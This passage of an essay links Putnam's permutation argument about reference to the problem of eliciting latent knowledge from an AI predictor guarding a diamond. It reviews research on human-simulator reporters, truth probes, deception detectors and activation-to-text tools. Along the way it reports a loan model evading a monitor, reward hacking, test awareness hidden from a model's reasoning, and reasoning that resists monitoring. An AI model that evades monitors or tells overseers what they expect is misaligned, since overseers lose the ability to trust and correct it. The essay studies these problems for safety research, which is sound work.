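3. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that any consistent theory of this kind has a model. A model is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of the theory's words to those objects, on which every sentence of the theory comes out true. The objects might just be numbers.
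4. By the other theorem, the theory has models of every infinite size. Choose one with exactly as many objects as there are things in the world.
5. Pair each object in the model with one thing in the world, and let each word refer to the partners of the objects it stood for in the model.
6. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.

A realist will object that this interpretation does not capture what the words mean. But it agrees with every observation, and it meets every theoretical demand because it makes the whole theory true. Putnam asked what else could make an interpretation the intended one. If nothing else can, an ideal theory cannot be false. Putnam concluded that this kind of realism fails exactly where it claims to differ from Peirce's view.

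Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that the argument needs hardly any of this machinery. Nearly any theory, ideal or not, comes out true of nearly any world on some interpretation, provided that the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it. So if the argument worked, it would also make true the theory of the astronomers who believed in Vulcan, since that theory was consistent too. Lewis found the conclusion so incredible that he thought the only task was to find the mistake.

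### A permutation of three objects

Words can change their reference while sentences stay true, as in a version of the swapped-diamond case with only three objects. The thieves have the diamond, the fake is on the pedestal, and the camera is filming the fake. Now suppose that what every word refers to changes, with the fake taking the place of the diamond, the camera taking the place of the fake, and the diamond taking the place of the camera.

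| Expression | Usual reference | Permuted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the fake |
| "the fake" | the fake | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is gone" | applies to the diamond | applies to the fake |
| "is on the pedestal" | applies to the fake | applies to the camera |
| "is filming" | relates the camera to the fake | relates the diamond to the camera |

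"The diamond is gone" is true on both the usual interpretation and the permuted one, because on the permuted one "the diamond" refers to the fake and "is gone" applies to the fake. "The camera is filming the fake" stays true for the same reason. "The diamond is on the pedestal" stays false, because "the diamond" refers to the fake and "is on the pedestal" applies only to the camera.

This works for every sentence. Write π(x) for the object that replaces x. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to π(x). So the name's new referent satisfies the predicate exactly when the old one did. By Tarski's rules, the truth of longer sentences, including those with "not", "or" or "everything", depends only on which objects satisfy which predicates, so their truth doesn't change either. Three objects have six possible arrangements, including the usual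 one, and ten objects have 3,628,800.

Asking what would be true if things had gone differently doesn't rule out the permuted interpretation, because we can make the same replacements in every possible situation. Putnam invented the predicates "cat\*" and "mat\*", which apply to cherries and trees, respectively, in the actual world. He defined them so that "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible situation. Nozick's tracking conditions don't settle which interpretation is correct either, because they concern only whether a person's belief would vary with the truth of the claim.

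The permutation in the table would not harm the overseers, since "the diamond is gone" would still be true in exactly the situations in which the diamond is gone. A less thorough change could harm them a lot. Suppose they falsely believe that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the camera is filming it. If we let "the diamond" refer to the fake and leave the other words alone, both beliefs come out true, although the thieves still have the real diamond. Putnam's argument allows this sort of change too.

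### Causes, natural properties and "more theory"

Many philosophers hold that causes help to fix reference. Astronomers gave Neptune its name in 1846 and later speakers picked it up from them, so today's uses of the name trace back to the planet. Uses of "Vulcan" do not trace back to any planet. On this view, "the diamond" refers to the stone that people put in the vault and talked about, even after the thieves have swapped it.

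Putnam replied that "causes" needs an interpretation as much as "cat" does. If we permute the reference of "causes" along with everything else, "The diamond causes people to say 'the diamond'" remains true, although "the diamond" now refers to the fake and "causes" to some other relation. For him, a causal theory of reference is only more theory to interpret. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) gave a similar answer to people who appeal to observations that someone could have made but didn't. Talk about what someone *would* have observed also needs interpreting.

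Lewis, following Michael Devitt, thought this confuses a constraint with a description of the constraint. Suppose a rule requires the vault to be locked. Nobody can comply by hanging up a notice that reads "The vault is locked" and choosing a meaning for "locked" that makes the notice true. Similarly, a causal theorist requires that words stand in a certain causal relation to things, not merely that the sentence "Words stand in that relation to things" come out true.

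Lewis explained why Putnam's reply is hard to beat in a debate. Whatever words the causal theorist uses, Putnam can ask what fixes *their* reference, and the causal theorist can only repeat the same answer. Repeating it begs the question, but the answer may still be correct. Putnam exempted people who believe in a special mental power of grasping what words refer to, but Lewis noted that "grasps" would need interpreting too if "causes" does.

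The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) describes Michael Resnik's separate reason for distinguishing between meeting a condition and making a sentence about that condition true. A consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, so it can't state the condition that an interpretation makes all of them true. An interpretation can still meet that condition.

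Set theory provides a real example of an unintended interpretation. In set theory, one can prove that there are too many real numbers to pair off with the whole numbers. In 1922 Thoralf Skolem pointed out that the same axioms have interpretations with only as many objects as there are whole numbers. The theorem is still true on such an interpretation, because "no pairing exists" covers only the pairings that the interpretation contains. A realist can say that the phrase has changed its meaning. Putnam concluded instead that neither the axioms nor the way people use them gives the phrase a single meaning to begin with.

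Lewis thought that causal theories often work but sometimes fail, so he looked for a further constraint in the things that words refer to. Most collections of things are arbitrary. His example is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Other groupings, such as the things with a certain electric charge, reflect real similarities. Developing a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, Lewis proposed that more natural things and groupings are more eligible for words to refer to. On this view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and giving our words natural referents. A theory can then be false, because an interpretation that would make it true may be too unnatural. Putnam called this talk "medieval-sounding", but Lewis didn't see that as a fault.

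Naturalness is a good reason to reject the permuted predicates. On the permuted interpretation, "is gone" applies to the fake if the diamond is gone and to the camera if the fake is gone, which is not a very natural property. But naturalness does little to rule out "the diamond" referring to the fake, since one stone is about as natural an object as another. We seem to need the causal history to rule that out.

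According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers appear to side with Lewis and Resnik, although Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have defended more sophisticated versions of Putnam's argument. Putnam himself eventually gave up the argument. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes his 2015 verdict that "'Realism and Reason' was wrong." He had come to accept that a claim we are entitled to believe as part of our best theory might be false, and that there might be no way to verify that it is false.

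Lewis was confident that something fixes reference even if nobody can say what. That confidence is reasonable for our own words, but it doesn't help someone work out what an unfamiliar machine's states refer to.

### Cheap truth in the vault

One critic of the diamond project, writing from a logician's point of view, argues that training a reporter would reproduce Putnam's problem in practice. In effect, training searches for a dictionary between English and the predictor's internal states, and it rewards any dictionary that makes the overseers' answers true. That standard is easy to meet, so if the patterns happened to fit, the best-scoring dictionary might translate "diamond" as the state that the predictor uses for eggs. Unlike a speaker of a foreign language, the predictor never corrects a bad translation.

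More training examples would expose many of these scrambled dictionaries, because different things in the world rarely have exactly the same structure. The critic worries more about a reporter that no number of examples would expose. It would predict what the overseers would say, then construct an interpretation of the predictor's states that made this answer true. Logicians have general methods for constructing such interpretations. The reporter would be an honest translator in the sense that everything it reported as true would be true on its own interpretation, but it would always give the same answers as a human simulator.

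A reporter that invented a new dictionary for every question would hardly be translating, and trainers could penalise the extra computation. It seems more likely that the reporter would make a simpler mistake. It might use one fixed dictionary that translates "the diamond is on the pedestal" as the predictor's state for "the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal". This translation would fit every training example in which the picture was accurate. Naturalness gives only a weak reason to reject it. A causal theory doesn't clearly exclude it either, because the diamond and the video are both among the causes of the predictor's state, and someone has to say which of them the state is about.

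The critic thinks that overseers should ask only what the predictor believes, whether or not the belief is true. If the predictor mistakenly concludes that thieves have taken the diamond, a reporter of its beliefs would say that the diamond is gone, while a reporter of the facts would say that it is in place. To be right about the facts in general, a reporter would have to do a great deal of science of its own, and whenever it disagreed with the predictor, its answers would not show what the predictor thought. The critic argues that to check whether a system is trying to do what it thinks people want, we need to know its thoughts, whether or not they are true.

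That is a sensible way to divide up the problem, but the overseers also want to know whether the diamond is safe. If only truths can be known, a reporter of the predictor's beliefs can pass on knowledge only when the predictor is right. Asking about beliefs doesn't avoid the question of truth either, because "the predictor believes that the diamond is gone" is also true or false, and the overseers have no list of correct answers to train on.

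The critic suggests finding the right dictionary by training the reporter on the judgements of people who study the internal workings of neural networks. The trainers would ask the reporter about one part of the predictor and compare its answer with what these experts concluded from examining that part. They would start with small parts and work up to questions about the diamond. The reporter could also use a record of how the predictor developed, much as someone might trace the name "Neptune" back to 1846. For instance, if the predictor were next trained on pictures of cats, the reporter could check the record for a new state that responded to cats.

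Putnam's reply applies here too, because the experts' answers are just more sentences. A reporter could learn to predict them, and the critic admits that it would then copy the experts' systematic errors. But the experts reach their answers by examining the predictor, while the overseers only watch its videos. Even a reporter that imitated the experts perfectly would therefore have to use some information about the predictor's structure.

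### Alice and Bob

Philosophers sometimes imagine a "radical interpreter", who knows all the facts that could settle what a language means but doesn't yet understand it. An interpreter who knew every physical fact could look directly for a match between the predictor's states and the world. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski calls this thought experiment useful but thinks that, for many purposes, making the interpreter all-knowing simplifies too much. The interpreter would have to see reality without describing it in any language, and making the story precise would require assuming what reality is made of.

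Demski instead imagines Alice, an ordinary reasoner with limited knowledge, who wants to judge which of Bob's beliefs are true. She can compare them only with her own beliefs, not with reality, so when she judges one true, she has found only that she shares it. She may be wrong, but only if her own beliefs are mistaken. To compare beliefs, she and Bob need terms that don't depend on where either is standing. If they are facing each other, a door on Alice's left is on Bob's right, but both can say that it is to the west. Once they have translated their beliefs into shared terms, Bob's belief corresponds to Alice's if the two are the same.

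A commenter objected that this covers only agreement between Alice and Bob, not whether Bob's beliefs correspond to reality. Demski's essay concedes much of the objection, since it leaves the idea of truth independent of any agent as an unsolved puzzle.

Demski's picture counts against treating anyone's present agreement as truth. Suppose Alice is an overseer and Bob is the predictor in the swapped-diamond case. Alice thinks the diamond is in place, so she judges that Bob's belief is false. The next day she inspects the stone and finds that it is a fake. She will now say that Bob was right the day before, when they disagreed, not that his belief became true when she came to share it. So by "true" she doesn't mean "the same as what I believe", even though she has only her own beliefs to judge by. She can also suspect that she and Bob agree about something and are both wrong. Someone who defines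 truth by ideal consensus can accept all of this, because further inquiry might correct them both, but Demski's picture gives no reason to prefer that definition to correspondence.

Appealing to consensus doesn't avoid Putnam's problem either. Suppose Bob speaks English, but his words have the permuted references in the table. He and Alice would accept the same sentences in every situation. Yet when they both said "The diamond is gone," she would be talking about the diamond and he would be talking about the fake. Whether they agree depends on what determines the reference of their words, so an account based on agreement needs a theory of reference as much as correspondence does. Kusch, who thinks a community gives words their meaning by agreeing on how to use them, could deny that there is any hidden difference between Alice and Bob. But he would then have to say that an unfamiliar machine's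 states mean nothing in our language until we agree on how to translate them, so there would be no right translation for the overseers to discover.

### When the two sets of concepts do not line up

In the swapped-diamond case, we can suppose that the predictor has a state that stands for the diamond and that the overseers have trouble picking it out. In the no-counterpart case, there may be no such state. Putnam's problem was that too many interpretations fit perfectly, but with an ontology mismatch, perhaps several of the interpretations we would take seriously fit fairly well and none fits perfectly.

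The critic who warned that truth can be too easy to attain gives an example of a mild mismatch. In 1763 people used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that they could not tell apart. Suppose the vault holds a lump of jadeite, and the predictor forecasts a process that will turn it into nephrite. If the overseers ask whether the jade will still be there, a reporter can truthfully answer yes. But if they cared about jadeite in particular, they will have lost something they had no word for.

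If the reporter adopts the vocabulary that science will eventually reach, its words can match the world and still give the overseers a false belief, because they interpret the words differently. The critic imagines overseers who have never distinguished moonshine from water and call both "water". A thief replaces their bottle of moonshine with a bottle of H2O. A reporter using the later vocabulary would correctly answer that the vault still holds a bottle of water, and the overseers would wrongly conclude that nobody had touched the bottle.

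Lewis thought that if two imperfect candidates for a word's reference are about equally good, the word refers equally to both. He mentions Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics, which could stand for either of two quantities that relativity distinguishes. This indeterminacy is much milder than the kind Putnam described, because the two candidates have a lot in common.

The predictor's state might be indeterminate in the same way. Suppose it has two good translations, "the diamond is gone" and "the carbon atoms that were on the pedestal are somewhere else". If someone crushed the diamond to powder and left the powder on the pedestal, only the first would be true. Naturalness might favour the translation about atoms, because Lewis counted the properties of basic physics as the most natural. The overseers' interests favour the one about the diamond. If nothing in the predictor's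 history or structure decides between them, there may be no fact about whether it believed that the diamond was gone. In the test case, though, thieves have carried off the whole stone, so the predictor's belief is true on both translations. Either one would give the overseers reason to look for the thieves.

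## Whether models record what is true separately from what people would say

If researchers could correctly translate a model's internal states into English, they could look up what the model represents as true. They might also find a very similar record of what people would say. A model trained on human writing may learn both because both help it predict text. It can better predict an old medical column if it represents the belief that stress causes ulcers, and a modern laboratory report if it represents the role of bacteria.

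How far a model's record of what is true could differ from its record of what people would say depends on the account of knowledge. On the correspondence account, truth and opinion can differ on almost any question about the world. The ideal-consensus account also separates truth from what people would say now, because inquiry may not be finished. On Kusch's account, a model would have no separate truth to record on a question that the community has settled.

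### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. An agent here can be any system that chooses answers. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides, and every other variable is latent for that agent. Neptune was latent for astronomers until Galle saw it through a telescope. In the vault, the diamond's location is latent for the overseers.

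The definitions need two models of the same environment. The true model contains the real causes and probabilities, and the agent's model contains those the agent assumes. Suppose someone asks for the value of a variable Y, and the agent, having observed *o*, answers *y*.

- The answer is truthful if and only if Y = *y*.
- The answer is honest if and only if, for every other possible value *z*, Pr(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(Y = *z* | *o*) in the agent's own model.

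A truthful answer is correct, and an honest one is the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, but this time they mislead him. Another ignores an accurate report because he wrongly thinks someone has bribed his linesmen. Both make honest calls that are not truthful, the first because his information was misleading and the second because he was wrong about its source. A call can also be truthful without being honest, as when a referee who thinks a player was offside allows the goal to please the crowd and happens to be right.

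An honest answer can fall well short of knowledge. If the predictor had a credence of 0.4 that the diamond was in a thief's pack and 0.3 for each of two other places, its honest answer would be "in a thief's pack", even though that is probably wrong.

Friedl and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. What the agent observes must settle the question, so that one value of Y always has probability 1 in the true model, and the agent must be very capable. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent that adapts almost perfectly to every change in its environment must have an almost correct causal model of it. If the agent's expected reward is at most δ below that of the best possible policy, the probabilities in its model differ from the true ones by at most about C × δ, where C depends on the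 environment. The agent's model therefore gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, so the agent's best guess is always true once Cδ is less than a half. If C were 5, for example, a δ below 0.1 would be enough.

The requirement about observations is strict. The predictor's credence of 0.98 that the diamond is gone might reflect small errors in its model, which the theorem allows. But if its observations really leave a 2 per cent chance that the diamond is in place, even a perfect agent would sometimes be honest but wrong.

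### Why correct feedback may not be enough

Trainers can reward only the answers that an evaluator judges to be true, even if honest and truthful answers coincide and the obvious plan is to reward true ones. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a node for the evaluator, who rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator to any evaluator, including a machine.

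Suppose trainers use 1,000 cases in which the evaluator is always right. The agent later meets 100 new cases, and the evaluator would be wrong about 30 of them. For simplicity, suppose also that the honest agent's best guesses are always correct.

| Agent | Training answers rewarded | Later answers that are true | Later answers the evaluator would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
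| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The two agents give the same answers throughout training, so no score based on those answers can favour the honest one. Another 10,000 cases of the same kind would not help. The general proof similarly compares a reward for saying what is true with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour earns the most under both rewards there, but they favour different behaviour wherever else the evaluator is wrong. Training that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, even if all the feedback was correct.

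Mistakes by the evaluator during training can favour the simulator over the honest agent. Suppose the trainers add the 100 later cases to the training set, with the evaluator's verdicts as labels. The honest agent now earns 1,070 rewards out of 1,100, and the simulator earns all 1,100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that performs as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm. If the evaluator gave the wrong verdict on a random 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the true answer would still be the agent's best guess about each verdict, and an honest agent would earn as much as one following any other policy.

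The paper's title is stronger than its main result. The theorem rules out a guarantee against the bad outcome but does not establish how likely that outcome is. It also does not cover training that treats equally successful agents differently, for example by penalising long computations or examining what happens inside the agent.

The most important assumption is that the developers and the agent have the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. In the unknown-physics case, the overseers lack a concept for what is happening to the transistors, but they and the predictor presumably share the variable the overseers are asking about, so the definitions of truth and honesty still seem to apply. The definitions don't seem to apply in the no-counterpart case, and Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's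 model.

They also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, that each question asks for the value of a single variable, and that the evaluator reasons with the true model of the world, which they admit is too optimistic. The theorem on when honesty and truth coincide also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward. That assumption would fail if the overseers sent guards to the vault because the agent said the diamond was gone, and the agent's reward depended on what the guards found.

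The framework assumes that Y has a true value whatever the evaluator thinks, as a correspondence theorist would. Someone who defines truth as what ideal inquirers would agree on can accept the theorems too. An ideal evaluator would never be wrong, so rewarding agreement with it would reward truth, but no trainer has such an evaluator.

### Looking for truth without labels

If an agent's answers can't show whether it is honest, its internal states might. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, to these numbers to read some property from them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons. A researcher has the model process many texts about cats and finds that the neurons'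 average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and the researcher can measure how much the activity on a new text points in that direction.

To build a probe for truth in this way, researchers would normally need a list of true and false statements, and people would have to write the list. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without one. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and recorded the activations for each. They then fitted a probe that converts the activations into probabilities, *p*⁺ for the yes statement and *p*⁻ for the no statement. The fitting process had no information about which statements were true. It only tried to make the following penalty small:

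[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first part of the penalty is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part is small when at least one probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from always outputting 0.5. The penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and zero for 1 and 0.

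On ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe fitted with the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. The averages cover five models, because a sixth had already been trained on most of the questions.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to induce the models to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Information about the correct answer therefore remained in the model when its output got worse, which is good evidence that what a model contains can differ from what it outputs.

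It is weaker evidence that the probe had found truth. The penalty does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading agreed better with the known answers, though they suggest a way of settling this without labels. More seriously, many properties besides truth also hold for one answer and not the other. Suppose each question mentions what a character called Alice thinks the answer is. A probe that gives 1 to Alice's answer and 0 to the other has a penalty of exactly zero, however often she is wrong. A probe for what most people would say could have an equally low penalty.

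In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes for truth could pick up a character's opinion instead. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported the same year that probes for truth failed to generalise in basic ways, for instance from plain statements to negated ones. A probe that fails on negated statements has probably found something that only correlated with truth in its training examples.

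### Models with a habit of error

To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need cases where they know the two differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, making 96 copies in all. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared with a question, and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. For addition questions with "Bob", for example, they trained the copies to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

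They then fitted probes using only Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either one. Its behaviour on Bob's questions shows which it learned. These two possibilities are a small-scale version of the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the alternative to the truth is the model's own output.

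Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They report how much of the gap a probe closed between a low benchmark, which follows Bob's answers, and a high one, which follows the correct answers:

(probe's score − low benchmark) / (high benchmark − low benchmark).

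The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap. A harder test used probes fitted to Alice's easiest questions on Bob's hardest. The average benchmarks were 0.53 and 0.87, and the best method closed 75 per cent of the gap between them, for a score of roughly 0.79. Probes of the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those of the later layers were less predictable. This makes sense if a model works out the answer first and only later prepares what it will say.

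The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues closed 54 per cent of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they fitted it as its inventors intended, to all the questions, including Bob's. This fits the finding about characters' opinions. When the data include both Alice and Bob, a consistent pattern need not be the true one.

The arithmetic results are particularly useful because the answer to 23 + 45 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the researchers could check what the probe recovered without relying on a labeller's judgement. The best method closed 81 per cent of the gap for addition and 88 per cent for multiplication.

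But Mallen and colleagues had trained the models to give correct answers for Alice, so they knew this information could be found in the models. They had also added Bob's mistakes to models that were already trained, usually by changing the weights as little as possible. A model that learned human errors from the start of its training might not represent them so separately from the truth. Bob's hardest questions were hard only by measures such as the size of the numbers, and the researchers still knew the answers, which they needed to score the probes.

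They also tried an alarm that works without identifying the truth. They recorded how the probes' outputs usually varied from layer to layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question departed from that pattern. Without seeing any examples of Bob's mistakes, this method separated his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. In the vault, overseers might use an alarm like this to detect that the reporter was producing its answer in an unusual way, but they could not use it to find out where the diamond was.

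A model's internal state can also indicate where its answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) made one set of questions whose answers were only in the prompt and another whose answers were only in the model's memory. Probes told the two sets apart with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording explains only a small part of the probes' success.

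The distinction between sources of a claim is easily confused with the distinction between truth and opinion. If the overseers tell the predictor that the diamond is safe, its states may show that the claim came from them. But most of the information stored in a language model also came from things people wrote. Brink and colleagues found that errors increased by up to 70 per cent when a model used the wrong source for its answer, but using the right source did not guarantee that the answer was true.

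### What a score against human labels measures

In most experiments, researchers score a probe against labels that people supplied. Suppose the labellers are right about 950 of 1,000 statements. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would score 95 per cent, and one that tracked the labellers' opinions perfectly would score 100 per cent. A researcher who wanted the probe that tracks truth, but chose the one with the higher score, would get the one that tracks opinion.

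Researchers can tell the two probes apart only by the 50 mislabelled statements, and they need another way to find out whether those are true. They can do the arithmetic for a sum or use a program to check each step of a mathematical proof. Some factual mistakes are discovered later, as the one about ulcers was. Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes carried over from Alice's questions to Bob's, and they rightly scored the probes only on questions where Alice and Bob disagreed. Without such questions, a high score shows that a probe agrees with the labellers, but not whether it does so because both are right.

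Labellers and the model may also share a mistake because they learned from the same books. The model may then have no internal record of the truth, and a probe that agrees with the labellers may be reporting the model's beliefs correctly. In that case, the shared mistake shows that the model lacks some knowledge, but not whether it is honest.

### Testing a lie detector

Some researchers hope to detect deception without first finding out what is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to tell whether such a detector works. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the system believed and what it was trying to do, and they can't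 determine either from its words alone.

Animals show why this is hard. A dog may whine at the door as though it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, it has probably just learned a habit.

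Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or might simply have acquired a habit of criticising those applicants. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but think only further investigation could settle the question.

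Language models rarely deceive people in their usual role as helpful assistants, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage lying. When a model lies in one of these situations, it is unclear whether it is trying to mislead anyone or just playing a part.

The most relevant difficulty for the diamond is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a bank is solvent, and in another, after reading a memo, that it is not. Both answers were honest if the memo persuaded the model, but the second was dishonest if the model only went along with the memo. Smith and colleagues show that some prompts seem to change models' beliefs, so a contradiction between two answers isn't enough to prove a lie. Probing helps if the correct answer can still be read from the model's states, but as with the rock in orbit, a system can contain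 information without believing it.

Researchers could try to detect any statement the model believes is false, whatever the statement's purpose. They would still need to identify the model's beliefs, but not its goals. Smith and colleagues think this and several other workarounds are worth trying but probably not sufficient. They recommend changing the situation slightly to see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model had a particular belief or goal.

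Even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not be enough for the overseers. A human simulator need not be trying to make them believe anything, just as the dog that whines out of habit isn't. A detector that responded only to deceptive intent could therefore work correctly and still not flag the reporter's false statement that the diamond was on the pedestal.

### Turning activations into text

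A probe detects only what researchers built it to detect, but more recent tools produce descriptions in ordinary language. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. These are close to what Christiano and colleagues wanted from a reporter, and they share its weakness. To the extent that their training relies on answers people already have, they could learn to give the answers people expect.

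*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that does not use human answers. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which requires the description to contain much of the information in the activation.

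A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the description is accurate in English. The two copies could use words in the wrong senses, as in the scrambled dictionary that mixed up diamonds and eggs, and still reconstruct well. Because both copies start out using English normally, a complete change of vocabulary is unlikely, but smaller distortions could persist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. But they found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main case studies with other methods.

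In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It refused on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it.

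In this case, the researchers knew that the situation was a test, which provides an independent check. The model's states apparently contained something true that it didn't say. This is the clearest recent evidence that a model's internal record can differ from what it says. It doesn't yet show that the model records truth separately from what *people* would say, because a person reading the same story might well suspect a test too.

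Other detectors target particular kinds of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. Researchers can often confirm cheating from what the model did, so they can label examples without relying on its beliefs. But the signal may show only that the model is in the kind of situation where it cheats. To justify the word "know", we would also want evidence that the model used the signal.

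These tools are becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. In December 2026 it gave priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and some of Anthropic's monitors are already based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

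Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. More ambitious methods had disappointed people by then. Astral Codex Ten recounts how researchers tried to map combinations of neurons to concepts such as "God", but different teams got different maps of the same model. The maps generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical tasks such as lie detection.

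### Staging a theft

The overseers could use these methods on the swapped-diamond case by staging thefts themselves. One group would sometimes replace the diamond with a fake and record what it had done. A second group would watch only the video and say where it thought the diamond was. If a probe of the predictor's states matched the first group's records even when the swap had fooled the second group, the probe would be tracking more than what a viewer would say.

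The probe might still be tracking what the first group believed. That group is only a better-informed evaluator, so the result of Friedl and colleagues applies to it too. If the group overlooked some thefts, the probe's answers about those thefts could show whether it tracks the truth or the group's beliefs, but only after someone else had discovered them. Each such test can separate truth from a particular group's opinion, provided somebody knows more than that group.

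Researchers can't stage the unknown-physics case, because nobody knows how to produce the effect. The overseers would have to rely on a probe that had worked on tampering they understood, and hope that it also worked on tampering they didn't. The experiments with Alice and Bob offer some reason for hope, since probes that researchers fitted to easy questions did fairly well on hard ones, but people already knew the answers to all of those questions. Because experiments of this kind depend on known answers, they also couldn't show whether a model tracks the truth or what inquirers would eventually agree on.

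## Whether human inquiry can take in what a predictor knows

If people could always work out what a predictor has learned, it would matter little in practice whether truth is a match with the world or what inquirers would eventually agree on. On either view, overseers who wanted to know about the diamond should just keep investigating. The choice between these views matters more if a predictor can learn things that people would discover only much later, or never.

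### Why training might get ahead of science

Christiano and colleagues reached this problem while looking for better ways to train a reporter. A reporter that copies the overseers' reasoning fails when a plan uses something they don't understand, so one remedy is to help them understand more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people normally do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They imagine AI assistants speeding this up. To give the remedy its best chance, they assume the assistants explain their results honestly. The better-informed overseers could then label examples that would have fooled them before.

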